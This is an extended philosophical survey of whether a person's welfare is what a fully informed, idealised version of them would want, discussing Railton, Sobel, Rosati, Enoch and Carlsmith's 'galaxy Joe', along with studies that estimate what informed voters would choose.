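Shemmer argues that the ideal advisor needs a standard for giving advice, and that full information doesn't supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that is a fact about John, not about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and a life of toil for his actual self, that would only show that he had a cruel streak. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because to be benevolent is to want someone's welfare, and welfare is what the account is supposed to define.

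Shemmer therefore relies on a weaker requirement, that the advisor's wishes be reasonable and respect the actual person's autonomy. He tests several readings of Railton's account against it, using the example of a man who is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. If the advisor just wants the man to stop wanting the drink, she hopes his desire will vanish for no reason he could understand. If she imagines that he knows everything she knows, he becomes a second ideal advisor, and his good is no longer distinct from hers. Shemmer thinks the only reading that works is one in which the advisor imagines that the man learns what she wants for him, and she may want only what it would then be reasonable for him to adopt. She must be able, at least in principle, to justify her advice to him or to someone he has good reason to trust.

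Shemmer concludes that an idealised advisor can give a man only advice that starts from goals he has, or has good reason to adopt, and adds facts that other people could in principle verify. She can warn him that his glass contains petrol, because he wants to stay alive and anyone can test the liquid. Suppose instead that he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and the advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer sees her preference as an effect of tasting vanilla, and nothing the man already wants gives him a reason to share it. She might claim that vanilla produces a delight he has felt before and wants to feel again, but nobody could check whether the two feelings are the same. Her tastes may also keep changing, which would leave her advice with no fixed content.

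This limit conflicts with a common intuition about welfare. A man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond film. The film is good, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama, and most people would say it would have been better for him. Yet no fact he could have checked beforehand would have given him a reason to choose it, so a reasonable advisor couldn't have wanted it for him. Shemmer thinks we must give up either this account of welfare or our intuition about the drama.

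A defender of the advisor can reply that the man wanted to enjoy his evening and she knew which film he would enjoy. Shemmer objects that desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is, so they can't take it for granted. But someone could define enjoyment without mentioning welfare, for example as wanting an experience to continue while having it. And if the advisor had been right about the last twenty films, the man would have good grounds to believe her about this one, even if neither of them could explain why. These replies weaken the limit, but they don't answer the question about standards. Two fully informed advisors could still disagree, with one recommending whatever the man would enjoy and the other whatever he would later be proud of.

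Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem about things that are good for a person in themselves. Like Lonnie, David is miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and he doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks whether we can tell if a fully informed David would want him to go, and argues that every answer causes trouble for Railton:

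- If we can't tell, David's good depends on desires that the theory leaves unexplained, and the account may be circular.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, so it isn't the independent fact that Railton was looking for. This answer also overlooks people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If we can tell because David would come to love music once he was fully informed, this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

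Much of this criticism can be answered. There may be a fact about what the informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it. When Railton calls a person's good independent, he means that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes it to be, and he includes Lonnie's existing tastes among the facts that determine it. An advisor who knew that the festival would bore David would have little reason to send him there.

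Zhuang is more persuasive about why Lonnie's case seems easy. We are confident that Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear fluids because we want to be healthy ourselves and assume that Lonnie does too. Many people don't care for music, so we can't make the same assumption about David, and Railton's definition gives us no other way to work out what his advisor would say.

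## Can one informed self compare whole lives?

David's advisor only has to compare a music festival with an evening of radio news, but an advisor would have to compare whole lives to say which career or marriage would be best for him. Sidgwick, as quoted by Sobel, thought a person's desires should rest on a perfect forecast of each option, "emotional as well as intellectual". Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all argued that nobody, however idealised, could have such a forecast of every life open to them.

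### Living every life in turn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that defining welfare by fully informed preferences is unworkable. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If a person's welfare depends on what she would prefer with full information, her informed self must know what each possible life would be like for her, and must compare them all from one point of view.
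2. Nobody can know some of these lives well enough without living them.
3. The informed self must therefore live them. Either she remembers each life as she starts the next, or she forgets it and recovers all her memories at the end.
4. If she remembers, her earlier lives change what the later ones are like, so she doesn't learn what they would be like for the actual person.
5. If she forgets, she ends up with verdicts reached from many viewpoints and has no reliable way to combine them.
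6. So no informed self can do what step 1 requires, and welfare cannot depend on what such a self would prefer.

Sobel illustrates the trouble with remembering through a person's possible first kisses. Ana might have hers at a school dance, or years later with someone she has loved for months. An informed Ana who has already lived through the dance cannot experience the later kiss as her first. Similarly, Campbell (2006) argues in *Phenomenal Well-Being* that if all of a person's possible lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will have its full effect only in the life she lives first.

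In both examples, memory spoils a moment, but it could also spoil a whole life that depends on not knowing something. Suppose Ana could have grown up in a remote convent where nobody has ever seen a play. If she lived that life while remembering ten years on the stage, she would not find out what it was like for a woman who had never heard of the theatre.

Forgetting solves this problem. Campbell compares the process to a series of dreams, each of which seems real while it lasts, after which the informed self wakes and remembers them all. But suppose Ana's evenings in the convent felt peaceful at the time, yet seem empty when she wakes and remembers the theatre too. If she trusts her present reaction, she may be misjudging the convent because she has also been an actress. If she trusts how each life seemed from inside, she has one verdict as a nun and another as an actress, each made without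 knowledge of the other life. She would then need a common scale for the two verdicts, which is the difficulty Pettigrew faced with past and future selves.

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author find three further worries in Sobel's paper. A person's viewpoint changes with age, so she has a different informed self for each date, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Living so many lives might also drive an informed self insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her would go mad.

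The last worry is that an informed self who has known something close to perfection may think the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might despair at the prospect of severe brain damage. This is especially awkward for Railton, because his Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place, which would mean losing most of his mental capacity.

### Sympathy and obtuseness

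Rosati doubts that the idea of one informed advisor who can compare whole lives is even coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the argument by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach does not acquire different tastes by eating it. But someone who chooses between living in close sympathy with other people and staying determinedly obtuse about their feelings also chooses which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already have a certain character. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no character of her own, and so nothing that could lead her to prefer one life to the other.

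Rosati's argument would still apply even if the advisor could acquire all her knowledge in an instant, without living any of the lives. Sobel's steps 3 to 5 concern how she could learn what the lives are like, whereas Rosati asks whether there would still be anyone capable of choosing once she had learned it.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that imagining one raises vexing problems. Campbell discusses a similar pair of lives, a sadist's and a philanthropist's, and concedes that nobody can fully appreciate the delight of causing suffering and the delight of relieving it at the same moment. But people can compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream from memory, even though they can't fully appreciate both at once either.

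An obtuse advisor might remember even the sympathetic lives obtusely. Campbell expects that experiencing so many other viewpoints would make the advisor less obtuse. This seems likely, but if living all those lives made the advisor sympathetic, he would no longer share the character of the obtuse man whose good he is judging.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, considers Rosati's related objection that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, though she may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that her ideals are among her motives. If so, the advisor of an obtuse man who wishes he were kinder can start from that wish. But some obtuse people have no such wish, and others are torn between two ideals.

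### Pictures and altered minds

Brandt wanted people to bring the relevant facts to mind vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be vividly represented in different ways, with different effects on desire. Suppose Ana is considering a knee operation. She could look at a film of the surgery, a film of a patient running upstairs a year later, or a drawing of a hundred patients with the three who got worse coloured red. All three may be accurate and vivid, yet each might leave her with a different preference. If she looks at all of them, the order may matter. Brandt can't tell her to use whichever representation produces the best desires, because his procedure is meant to define which desires are rational.

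Velleman raised a similar problem about knowing everything. No actual person can know everything, so someone would have to alter Ana's mind first, and many different alterations might make this possible. If she would prefer touring with a theatre company after one alteration and teaching drama after another, there is no single answer to what she would prefer if she knew everything. Campbell adds that a theorist who picks one alteration risks choosing it arbitrarily or for its results.

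Loeb's objections, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), are more empirical. Learning enough might take many lifetimes, and a person's judgements might keep changing as she learned more. Going through lives repeatedly could also make her bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that if she forgets each life before repeating it, the repetition will feel exactly like the first time.

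We could also stipulate that the informed self learns instantly and never gets bored. Loeb doubts that the laws of human psychology allow this. One reply is that these laws describe how human brains work, and that physics allows minds that work differently. But even if such a mind is possible, we have little idea what it would want for Ana.

Beaulieu maintains that full information would change a person's motives for the better. That is easy to accept when Ana stops wanting something because she has discovered a mistake, but less clear when she becomes immune to boredom. An advisor who could happily count blades of grass for a thousand years may have trouble appreciating how much the actual Ana would dislike it.

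### Two lives at a time

Campbell proposes that the informed self compare lives in pairs. A life gets two points each time she judges it better, one point each time she can't tell which is better, and none each time she judges it worse. Suppose she can't tell whether life X is better than Y, or whether Y is better than Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. The scores rank all three lives even though she couldn't decide two of the three comparisons.

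Campbell argues that all competent judges would rank lives in roughly the same way. If so, it would no longer matter whether we idealised a woman called Susan at five, twenty or fifty, or which of Velleman's alterations we used. But Campbell's judges rate how satisfying each life feels from inside, rather than saying which life they prefer. Campbell takes how satisfying a life feels to be a fact about the experience itself, so anyone who had exactly Susan's experience of eating strawberry ice cream would know how much she enjoyed it.

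Campbell separates satisfaction from preference because the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, which we can hope her informed self would not want for her. Campbell therefore offers the ranking as a measure of the quality of a life's experience, not of welfare as a whole. Even if the ranking works, it replaces fully informed preferences with a mental-state standard rather than defending them.

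If the informed selves reported preferences instead, the scoring could go wrong. Suppose an Ana who has lived as an actress and as a teacher prefers acting, and one who has lived as a teacher and as a nun prefers teaching. A third, who has lived as a nun and as an actress, prefers the convent because she has come to find applause embarrassing. Each life wins once and scores 2. If we add a second convent almost identical to the first, the two convents tie with each other. Teaching beats both and scores 4, each convent scores 3, and acting still scores 2. The scoring now ranks teaching as the best life for Ana because a second convent was added, although the only Ana who has tried both teaching and acting prefers acting.

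Sobel has since become more hopeful about comparing lives in pairs. In a postscript added when the 1994 paper was reprinted in *From Valuing to Value* (2016), he doubts that one mind has to hold so much experience. He suggests that a series of pairwise comparisons between possible futures might be enough, without comparing every option with every other. Bramble, in a review of the book, remains as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994 about building a reasonably detailed ranking this way.

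Pairwise comparison preserves full information about the two lives being compared and greatly reduces how much any advisor has to know, but it gives up the single informed self who knows all the lives. It also doesn't answer Rosati's argument, which needs only two lives, a sympathetic one and an obtuse one. The example of the school dance and the later kiss also involves only two lives, so pairwise comparison doesn't resolve it either.

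Sobel also suggests that a life's value might not depend on comparisons at all. We could measure how far a person's preferences are satisfied within a life, as a figure such as 74 per cent, so that nobody would have to appreciate two lives at once. Bramble objects that preferences about how one's life is going can hardly be well informed if one knows little about the other lives one could have led. The woman who left school at twelve might score very highly. Counting her preferences as they stand would return us to present preferences, but if we first told her about the life of study she missed, she would again have two lives to compare.

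### Knowing a life without living it

Sobel's argument also fails if people can know what a life would be like without living it. David Lewis wrote that only people who have smelled a skunk know what it is like, but he allowed that future neuroscience or magic might give someone that knowledge without the smell. As Sobel notes, Lewis required only that an idealised person be able to imagine with perfect accuracy. If Ana could imagine life in the convent exactly, she would not need to live there or forget anything afterwards.

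Ordinary people can already do some of this. A woman who remembers her own first kiss can imagine having had a different one, though she'll never have another. The example therefore seems less damaging than Sobel thought. A whole life in the convent is harder to imagine, because Ana would have to imagine every day of it while setting aside everything she knows about the world outside. The childless woman deciding about parenthood may have no similar memory to start from, and may face what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience.

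Anton Tupa goes further in a 2006 doctoral thesis, arguing that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Tupa finds it hard to see why knowing what something is like should matter for evaluating it, as long as the judge knows the facts. A doctor who has never had a migraine can know that migraines are worse than mild headaches, because patients who have had both say so. Likewise, an advisor who knew how content Ana would be each day in the convent, and what she would miss, might not need to know anything else.

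If Tupa is right, Sobel's argument does not undermine the appeal to fully informed preferences. Rosati's argument is also much weaker, because the advisor can keep one character throughout. But bare facts often leave people unmoved, so Tupa's advisor would have to be someone whom they moved to the right degree. A preference theorist cannot easily say what that degree is, since the advisor's reactions are supposed to determine how much each fact matters for Ana's good.

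### Leaving some lives unranked

A theory of welfare may not have to rank every pair of lives. A definition of "bald" can be useful without settling every borderline case, and perhaps some lives are neither better nor worse for Ana than others. A theory could say that one life is better for her than another only if every acceptable version of her informed self would prefer it, whichever alterations made her informed and however she pictured the facts. All of them would presumably prefer teaching to a life of constant pain. If they disagree about teaching and touring, the theory does not rank the two.

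This keeps the requirement of full information and gives up only the demand for a complete ranking. It is a good answer to Velleman, because many possible alterations no longer make every preference indeterminate. But it has the same weakness as Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous-choice criterion, under which a single contrary choice removes a ranking. The more versions of Ana a theorist accepts, the fewer rankings will remain, and the ones most likely to be lost are those of careers and relationships that would change what she cares about. Unanimity also does not protect her against a distortion that all her informed selves share. If they have all known near-perfection and all think her better off dead, the theory implies that she is.

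Another reply is to tolerate some mistakes. Crazy88 and the co-author point out that a theory defining a person's good by her advisor's wishes must give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what is good for her need only be reasonably accurate. Campbell similarly accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, since people's ordinary comparisons are much less reliable than those of his idealised judges. This is sensible for someone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare. But on a constitutive view, Ana's good is what her informed self wants for her, so there is no independent fact that could make the advisor's answer slightly wrong.

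### Asking for less information

Mark Murphy, who defends a theory based on actual desires in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), observes that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin makes the same point about Rosati, whose arguments apply only when "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a theory on which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Bernard Williams required even less, only that the person have no false beliefs.

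This reply replaces fully informed preferences with informed ones, the standard that Fumagalli defends. Under this standard, Ana could prepare to choose between touring and teaching by talking to actors who have toured for years, spending a fortnight on the road with a company, and sitting in on some drama lessons. None of this would require her to have a different mind or to experience a first kiss twice. She would still be recognisably the same person afterwards, so Rosati's worry about an advisor without a character would not arise.

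Loeb objects that if the relevant information is limited to the science of a person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she lives. Suppose a patient with a fever in 1800 preferred to be bled after hearing the best medical advice available. His preference would count as informed, but bleeding was no better for him than it would be for a patient today.

Norlin's wording suggests a way to avoid this problem. A theorist could count any fact that a person is able to grasp, whether or not anyone has discovered it, without asking him to live through other lives. This gives the right answer about bleeding, because the patient could have understood that it would weaken him, even though nobody yet knew it. It helps Ana less with her career, because even after her fortnight on the road she can only partly grasp what thirty years of touring would be like for her. A fortnight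 with a better company, or in better weather, might have left her with the opposite preference, which would have been just as well informed.

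## Why should the idealised self have authority?

Suppose every acceptable version of a fully informed Ana would choose touring, while the real Ana wants to teach. A theorist who tells her that touring would be better for her is relying on a preference she doesn't have. Preference theories appeal to many people because they let each person's own outlook settle what is good for them, so Ana may well ask why the outlook of someone who doesn't exist should overrule hers.

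### A good that leaves someone cold

Railton held that whatever is good for a person in itself must be something he would find attractive to some degree, at least if he were rational and aware. He called any other view "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". This is a powerful complaint against objective-list theories, which count friendship as good even for a man who would find nothing attractive in it however much he knew. But Railton's requirement applies only to the rational and aware version of the person. Something can be good for Lonnie even if he feels no attraction to it, as long as Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of him, does.

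Rosati holds that a person's good must be "made for" or "suited to" her as she actually is (quoted in Alwood 2023, *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*). If Ana doesn't share the concerns that her advisor has acquired by learning so much, the advisor's wishes may matter no more to her than a stranger's. Rosati therefore adds a second condition to the usual one. Ana must want the thing under improved conditions, and the actual Ana, when sober and aware, must be someone who would accept those conditions as authoritative. If she thinks about it clearly and sees no reason to trust someone who has lived a thousand lives, that person's preferences don't settle what is good for her.

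This gives the real Ana a say without ruling out ordinary advice, since nearly everyone would rather have the right facts when deciding about their knees. It works less well for people with odd views about good judgement. A member of a sect might, while sober and aware, trust only the preferences he would form after a week of fasting and chanting. A theorist must then either accept that those preferences determine his good or say that he would trust other conditions if he knew more, which again gives authority to an idealised self.

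Sobel thinks the worry about alienation is exaggerated. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, then it suits her, even if she doesn't want any now. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might feel alien. These examples are persuasive, but they involve very small changes that leave the rest of the person as she was. Shemmer's labourer, whose informed self has come to love proving theorems, would have to change much more, and he has more reason to feel that the informed self's enthusiasms are not his.

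Present-preference theories also allow people to be alienated from their own good. Alwood imagines John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his everyday desires is satisfied, he agrees that he got what he wanted but denies that it benefited him. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, John is wrong, and he could be wrong all his life. He would then be substantially alienated from his own good. Still, John has these desires, whereas Ana has no wish to go on tour. A preference theorist could say that nobody is *completely* alienated from getting what he wants. Alwood finds this plausible but points out that hedonists can say the same of pleasure, so the reply gives preference theories no advantage over hedonism.

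### Cleaning the watch

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges theories on which a person's idealised responses make things good for her. He compares idealising to maintaining a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to replace her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, every reading would be correct and a new battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if her good doesn't depend on what she wants, she should obviously consult the best-informed judge she can find. But if wanting things makes them good, it is not clear why her wants need improving first.

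The challenge targets constitutive theorists, for whom preferences are not evidence of anything further. It does not affect Hausman and McPherson, who treat preferences as evidence of welfare and so have a reason to prefer good evidence to bad.

Enoch looks for other reasons to idealise. One is that idealised preferences give the right answers, for instance about the man who mistakes petrol for gin. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because with enough ingenuity philosophers could construct many theories that fit the same cases. A theory therefore needs something else in its favour.

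David Lewis offered another reason, based on how people ordinarily think about what is good for them. When they are unsure about an option, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their preferences more afterwards. Enoch agrees that people do this. But he thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good independently of what anyone wants, and that imagining an option fully helps them find out whether it is one of those things.

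The last possibility is to revise the ordinary idea of value. A theorist can accept that people think of value as independent of their wants, deny that any such value exists, and offer idealised preferences as the closest workable replacement. Enoch concedes that his argument does not damage this position. Sobel observes that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch's conclusion counts against fewer theorists than it first seems to. The drawback is that if idealised preferences are a replacement for the ordinary idea of welfare, an economist who proposes present preferences as a more practical replacement has not made a mistake about what welfare is, but disagrees with the theorist about which replacement is more useful.

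### An honest taste test

Sobel also offers a justification that Enoch did not consider. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They might clean her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample, and run the test double-blind. Nobody has to know in advance which flavour ought to win, because the precautions are meant to give her an accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like.

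According to Sobel, idealisation has the same purpose. It is meant to get an independent fact right, but that fact is what an option would be like, not how good it is. In one sense, the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants the happy marriage she has imagined, not the one she would actually have. Once she knows what the real marriage would be like, any desire she still has for it is more truly a desire for that marriage. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want something they got.

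Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealised preferences to reach answers they had chosen in advance. Someone with that aim would be unlikely to pick a fully informed self, since nobody can tell what such a self would want.

Sobel's justification is stronger when information removes a desire than when it creates one. The bride's desire was aimed at something that doesn't exist, but the man who has never wanted pineapple has no misdirected desire for an advisor to redirect. Sobel can reply that the man wants to eat things he enjoys, and that pineapple is one of them. But then a desire he already has explains why pineapple is good for him, and he needs the information only to know how to satisfy it.

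Donald Hubin builds a theory on this reply. He counts only people's actual desires for things in themselves, and uses information to work out what would satisfy them. On this theory, if someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch objects that Hubin must also explain why some desires count and others don't. The objection would apply equally to Heathwood's theory, which ignores desires for things merely as means.

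Sobel takes this as evidence that Enoch has set the standard too high. Enoch assumes that a preference theorist would naturally start by counting every actual desire, since only actual desires connect a person's good with the person as she is. But this would include a smoker's craving that he hates and wants to lose. He may feel much more alienated from that craving than from the desires he would have with more information, so counting all his actual desires is a poor way to avoid alienation.

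Enoch maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the challenge stands. These theories reduce facts about value to facts about people's responses, but they rarely count all of people's actual responses. Sobel can explain why they should be selective, at least where a person misunderstands an option. However, his explanation justifies less idealisation than many theorists want. It supports giving Ana an accurate idea of touring and teaching, but not making her calm, consistent or more sympathetic, unless these changes help her see the options accurately. Even accuracy needs a limit, because Gibbard's diner loses his appetite for dinner with friends by accurately picturing their digestion.

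Other defenders of idealisation compare value to colour. Even if being red is a matter of how things look to us, we judge colours by daylight and not under an orange street lamp, and nobody thinks this requires redness to be independent of how things look. So it is at least coherent to hold that responses create a property and that only some responses count. But full information, unlike daylight, is not a normal condition for anybody. The comparison is a better argument for ignoring what Ana wants when she is drunk than for consulting an Ana who knows everything.

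Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* describes Dorsey's own theory as making idealisation part of the definition of valuing. Roughly, a person values something if she would believe, under the right conditions, that it is good for her. Ana may never have asked whether solitude is good for her, but she values it now if she would judge it good for her on considering the question properly, much as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. This is a neat reply to Enoch's challenge, because if all valuing involves idealisation, a theorist has no simpler, uncorrected kind of valuing to start from.

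Suppose Ana is already in the right conditions and asks whether solitude is good for her. On this theory, it is good for her if she would believe so in those conditions. Since she is in them, she has to find out whether she believes it, which is what she was trying to decide. If she forms a belief, it will be true, but the theory gives her nothing to base it on. Desires are less vulnerable to this problem, because people can want something without first deciding that it is good.

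### Galaxy Joe

None of these replies fully determines which changes to a person count as improvements. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there may be no good way to settle this. He had been inclined to think that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. His question is therefore wider than welfare, but ideal-advisor theories of welfare have to answer it too.

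It would be easy to justify the idealised self's authority if people's goals were written down somewhere. Carlsmith describes Clippy, an imaginary robot programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check that its goal hadn't changed, but they wouldn't need a cleverer Clippy to find out its goal, because they could read it in the software. People have a tangle of desires, habits and opinions. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into a definite set of preferences, but there is no written goal to check the result against.

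A fully informed person would also be very unlike a human being. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is kind of like happiness and compare it to abstract jazz. When ordinary Joe asks whether any of it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

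Ordinary Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a dreadful mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he went through whatever process produced galaxy Joe. But people who have been brainwashed also agree with the result, so he still needs to know whether this process was a good one.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the idealisation process. A theorist could choose it without consulting the person's attitudes, or the choice could depend on the person's actual attitudes or on her idealised ones.

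### Choosing the process for her

The obvious process to choose on Ana's behalf is to give her full information. Carlsmith feels the attraction of this, because someone who knows everything need not worry that another fact will prove her wrong. But he suspects that full information seems so authoritative because people think of easy cases, like that of the petrol, in which a fact corrects a mistake about means. Most preference theorists believe that facts alone cannot determine what people should want for its own sake. If so, knowing every fact won't settle how Ana should balance two things she wants for their own sakes, such as excitement and security.

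Carlsmith also asks what a dog would want if it had full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Few owners would think they had to consult such a being before deciding whether to put their dog to sleep. If a version of Ana with a brain that size does have authority over Ana, we need to explain why her case differs from the dog's.

What a person would want with full information may also depend on the order in which she receives it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it she would regard it as a revelation. Suppose there is also a memoir by a hospice nurse that makes readers devote themselves to others, and that whichever book Ana reads first leaves her immune to the second. She ends up an egoist if she starts with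 the novel and an altruist if she starts with the memoir, even though she reads both books and has the same information either way.

A theorist could avoid this by specifying an order, or by requiring a cool head, a vivid imagination or plenty of empathy. But each requirement favours some preferences over others. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what people want in a cool hour and not what they want in a hot one. Sobel's taste test helps a little, because researchers can vary the order of the flavours and look for a favourite that wins in every order. But there may be no such favourite between the two Anas.

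### Letting her choose it

The theorist might instead let Ana decide which process to trust. Rosati's second condition is close to this, since it asks what conditions the actual person would accept. One difficulty is that Ana may have no settled opinion. She might trust long reflection on some days and gut feeling on others. Telling her to decide by the best process would not help, because she has not settled which process is best. A club that can't agree on a voting rule would face the same problem if it were told to choose one by voting under the best rule.

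A second difficulty is explaining why her opinions about the process should outrank her other attitudes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Philosophers tend to assume that the ideal Harriet would lose the desire and keep the wish. That would make her nicer, but both attitudes are hers, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't obviously give it authority.

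Ana could also be wrong about which process to trust. Suppose she has great faith in silent meditation, and then learns that a year of it would make her stop caring about her friends. She might well take this as a reason to distrust meditation rather than to care less about her friends. But if her faith in meditation settles what is good for her, she isn't entitled to that conclusion. The problem is worse for people who would choose a process that shuts out new information early on, because they would never discover their mistakes.

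The third option is that these people would choose a better process if they were better informed. Taken literally, this is circular, because it uses an idealised self to decide how to idealise. A theorist can avoid this circularity by looking for a process that endorses itself, so that anyone who went through it would approve of having done so. But self-endorsement is too easy to achieve. Someone who could brainwash Ana into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the treatment. The egoist novel and the nurse's memoir might both pass the test, since each leaves its readers convinced that they now see things correctly.

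Checking the process more thoroughly leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step of their reasoning. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another group to check the checkers. In practice people stop when more thought isn't worth the trouble, as Rawls advised. But here the process is supposed to determine what is good, so wherever it stops, a longer process might have found a mistake.

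### Convergence and vagueness

If all reasonable processes would eventually lead Ana to the same preferences, we would not need to choose among them. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but when a reader asked, he guessed that individuals' conclusions would depend a fair amount on where they started. Even if the processes did converge, that would not prove that the result deserved authority. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take.

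The idealisation processes might also agree on much, but not everything. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and torturing cats would be a mistake by the standards of any plausible one. He adds that he might reasonably prefer a world designed by any of them to one he had to design without further thought. This is a sensible reason to defer to a wiser self when the alternative is to decide in ignorance. But it does not make each of those selves right about what is good for him, since some would design his life around things that others thought worthless.

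### One small step at a time

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a more cautious approach than going straight to galaxy Joe. A person could imagine a self only slightly better placed to think, perhaps one who isn't busy fending off catastrophes or competing with others. That self could choose the next improvement, the resulting self could choose another, and so on. The reader offered this as a useful way to look for what is good rather than a definition of it, and expected it to become less useful once the most obvious problems were resolved. Carlsmith agreed that it was a reasonable process to defer to.

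Small steps avoid some of the problems with the other options. The actual Ana has to approve only one modest change, such as a month free from money worries, and she can understand what she is approving. If she has misplaced faith in meditation, a later self has a chance to notice, which would not be so if the process were endorsed only once it was complete.

But a long series of acceptable steps can end somewhere unacceptable. Suppose Ana gives half the weight in her decisions to her friends and half to her work. Each new self gives her friends one percentage point less and regards the change as harmless. After fifty steps, she doesn't care about her friends at all. The first self would have rejected the last, although each self approved of the next. The first Ana could demand a veto over all the later ones, but then she would have to judge selves she may no longer understand. The reader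 also warned that even the first steps are not neutral, because an apparent improvement in a person's circumstances may strengthen some of her conflicting desires at the expense of others. A month free from money worries, for example, might strengthen Ana's love of travel more than her wish to be settled.

Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost making copies of itself, inventing new kinds of minds and building a whole civilisation. He would defer to the ghosts early on, but as they became harder to understand, he would be less sure that they still spoke for him.

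Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are candidate advisors, and that the actual person has to choose which of them to follow. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith responds that the friend can reject that self, even if every process the friend trusted would lead to it.

As a theory of welfare, this gives much of the authority back to the present person. Ana can still be mistaken about means, like the man who reaches for the petrol. But suppose she ignores an advisor who recommends touring, because she doesn't want to become someone who would prefer it. On Carlsmith's view, the fact that a fully informed Ana would want her to tour is one more thing for her to consider, but it doesn't by itself make her wrong to teach.

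## Estimating what an informed person would choose

Researchers can't ask a fully informed Ana whether she recommends touring, so they have to estimate idealised preferences from what real people say and do. Most compare people who know a lot about a subject with otherwise similar people who know less, and treat the difference in their preferences as the effect of ignorance.

### Voters who know more

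Some political scientists define a person's interests as her enlightened preferences. Jane Mansbridge, whom Scott Althaus quotes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, defines these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice before making it. This is as demanding as Railton's standard for Lonnie-Plus. In practice, researchers measure how informed people are by counting the questions they answer correctly in a political quiz.

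In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how each voter in six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, would have voted if fully informed, judging by better-informed voters from similar backgrounds. His results contradicted the view, held by many of his colleagues, that voters who knew little could use shortcuts to vote as if they knew a lot. Samuel Popkin had argued, for example, that Mexican American voters had good reason to be wary of President Ford in 1976 after he tried to eat a tamale with the husk still on. Bartels also found that individual voters' errors did not cancel out across the country. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, he put people's actual choices about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips.

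When researchers extended the method to include turnout, the results were less discouraging. More knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and strengthened their existing leanings, and the few votes that changed largely cancelled out.

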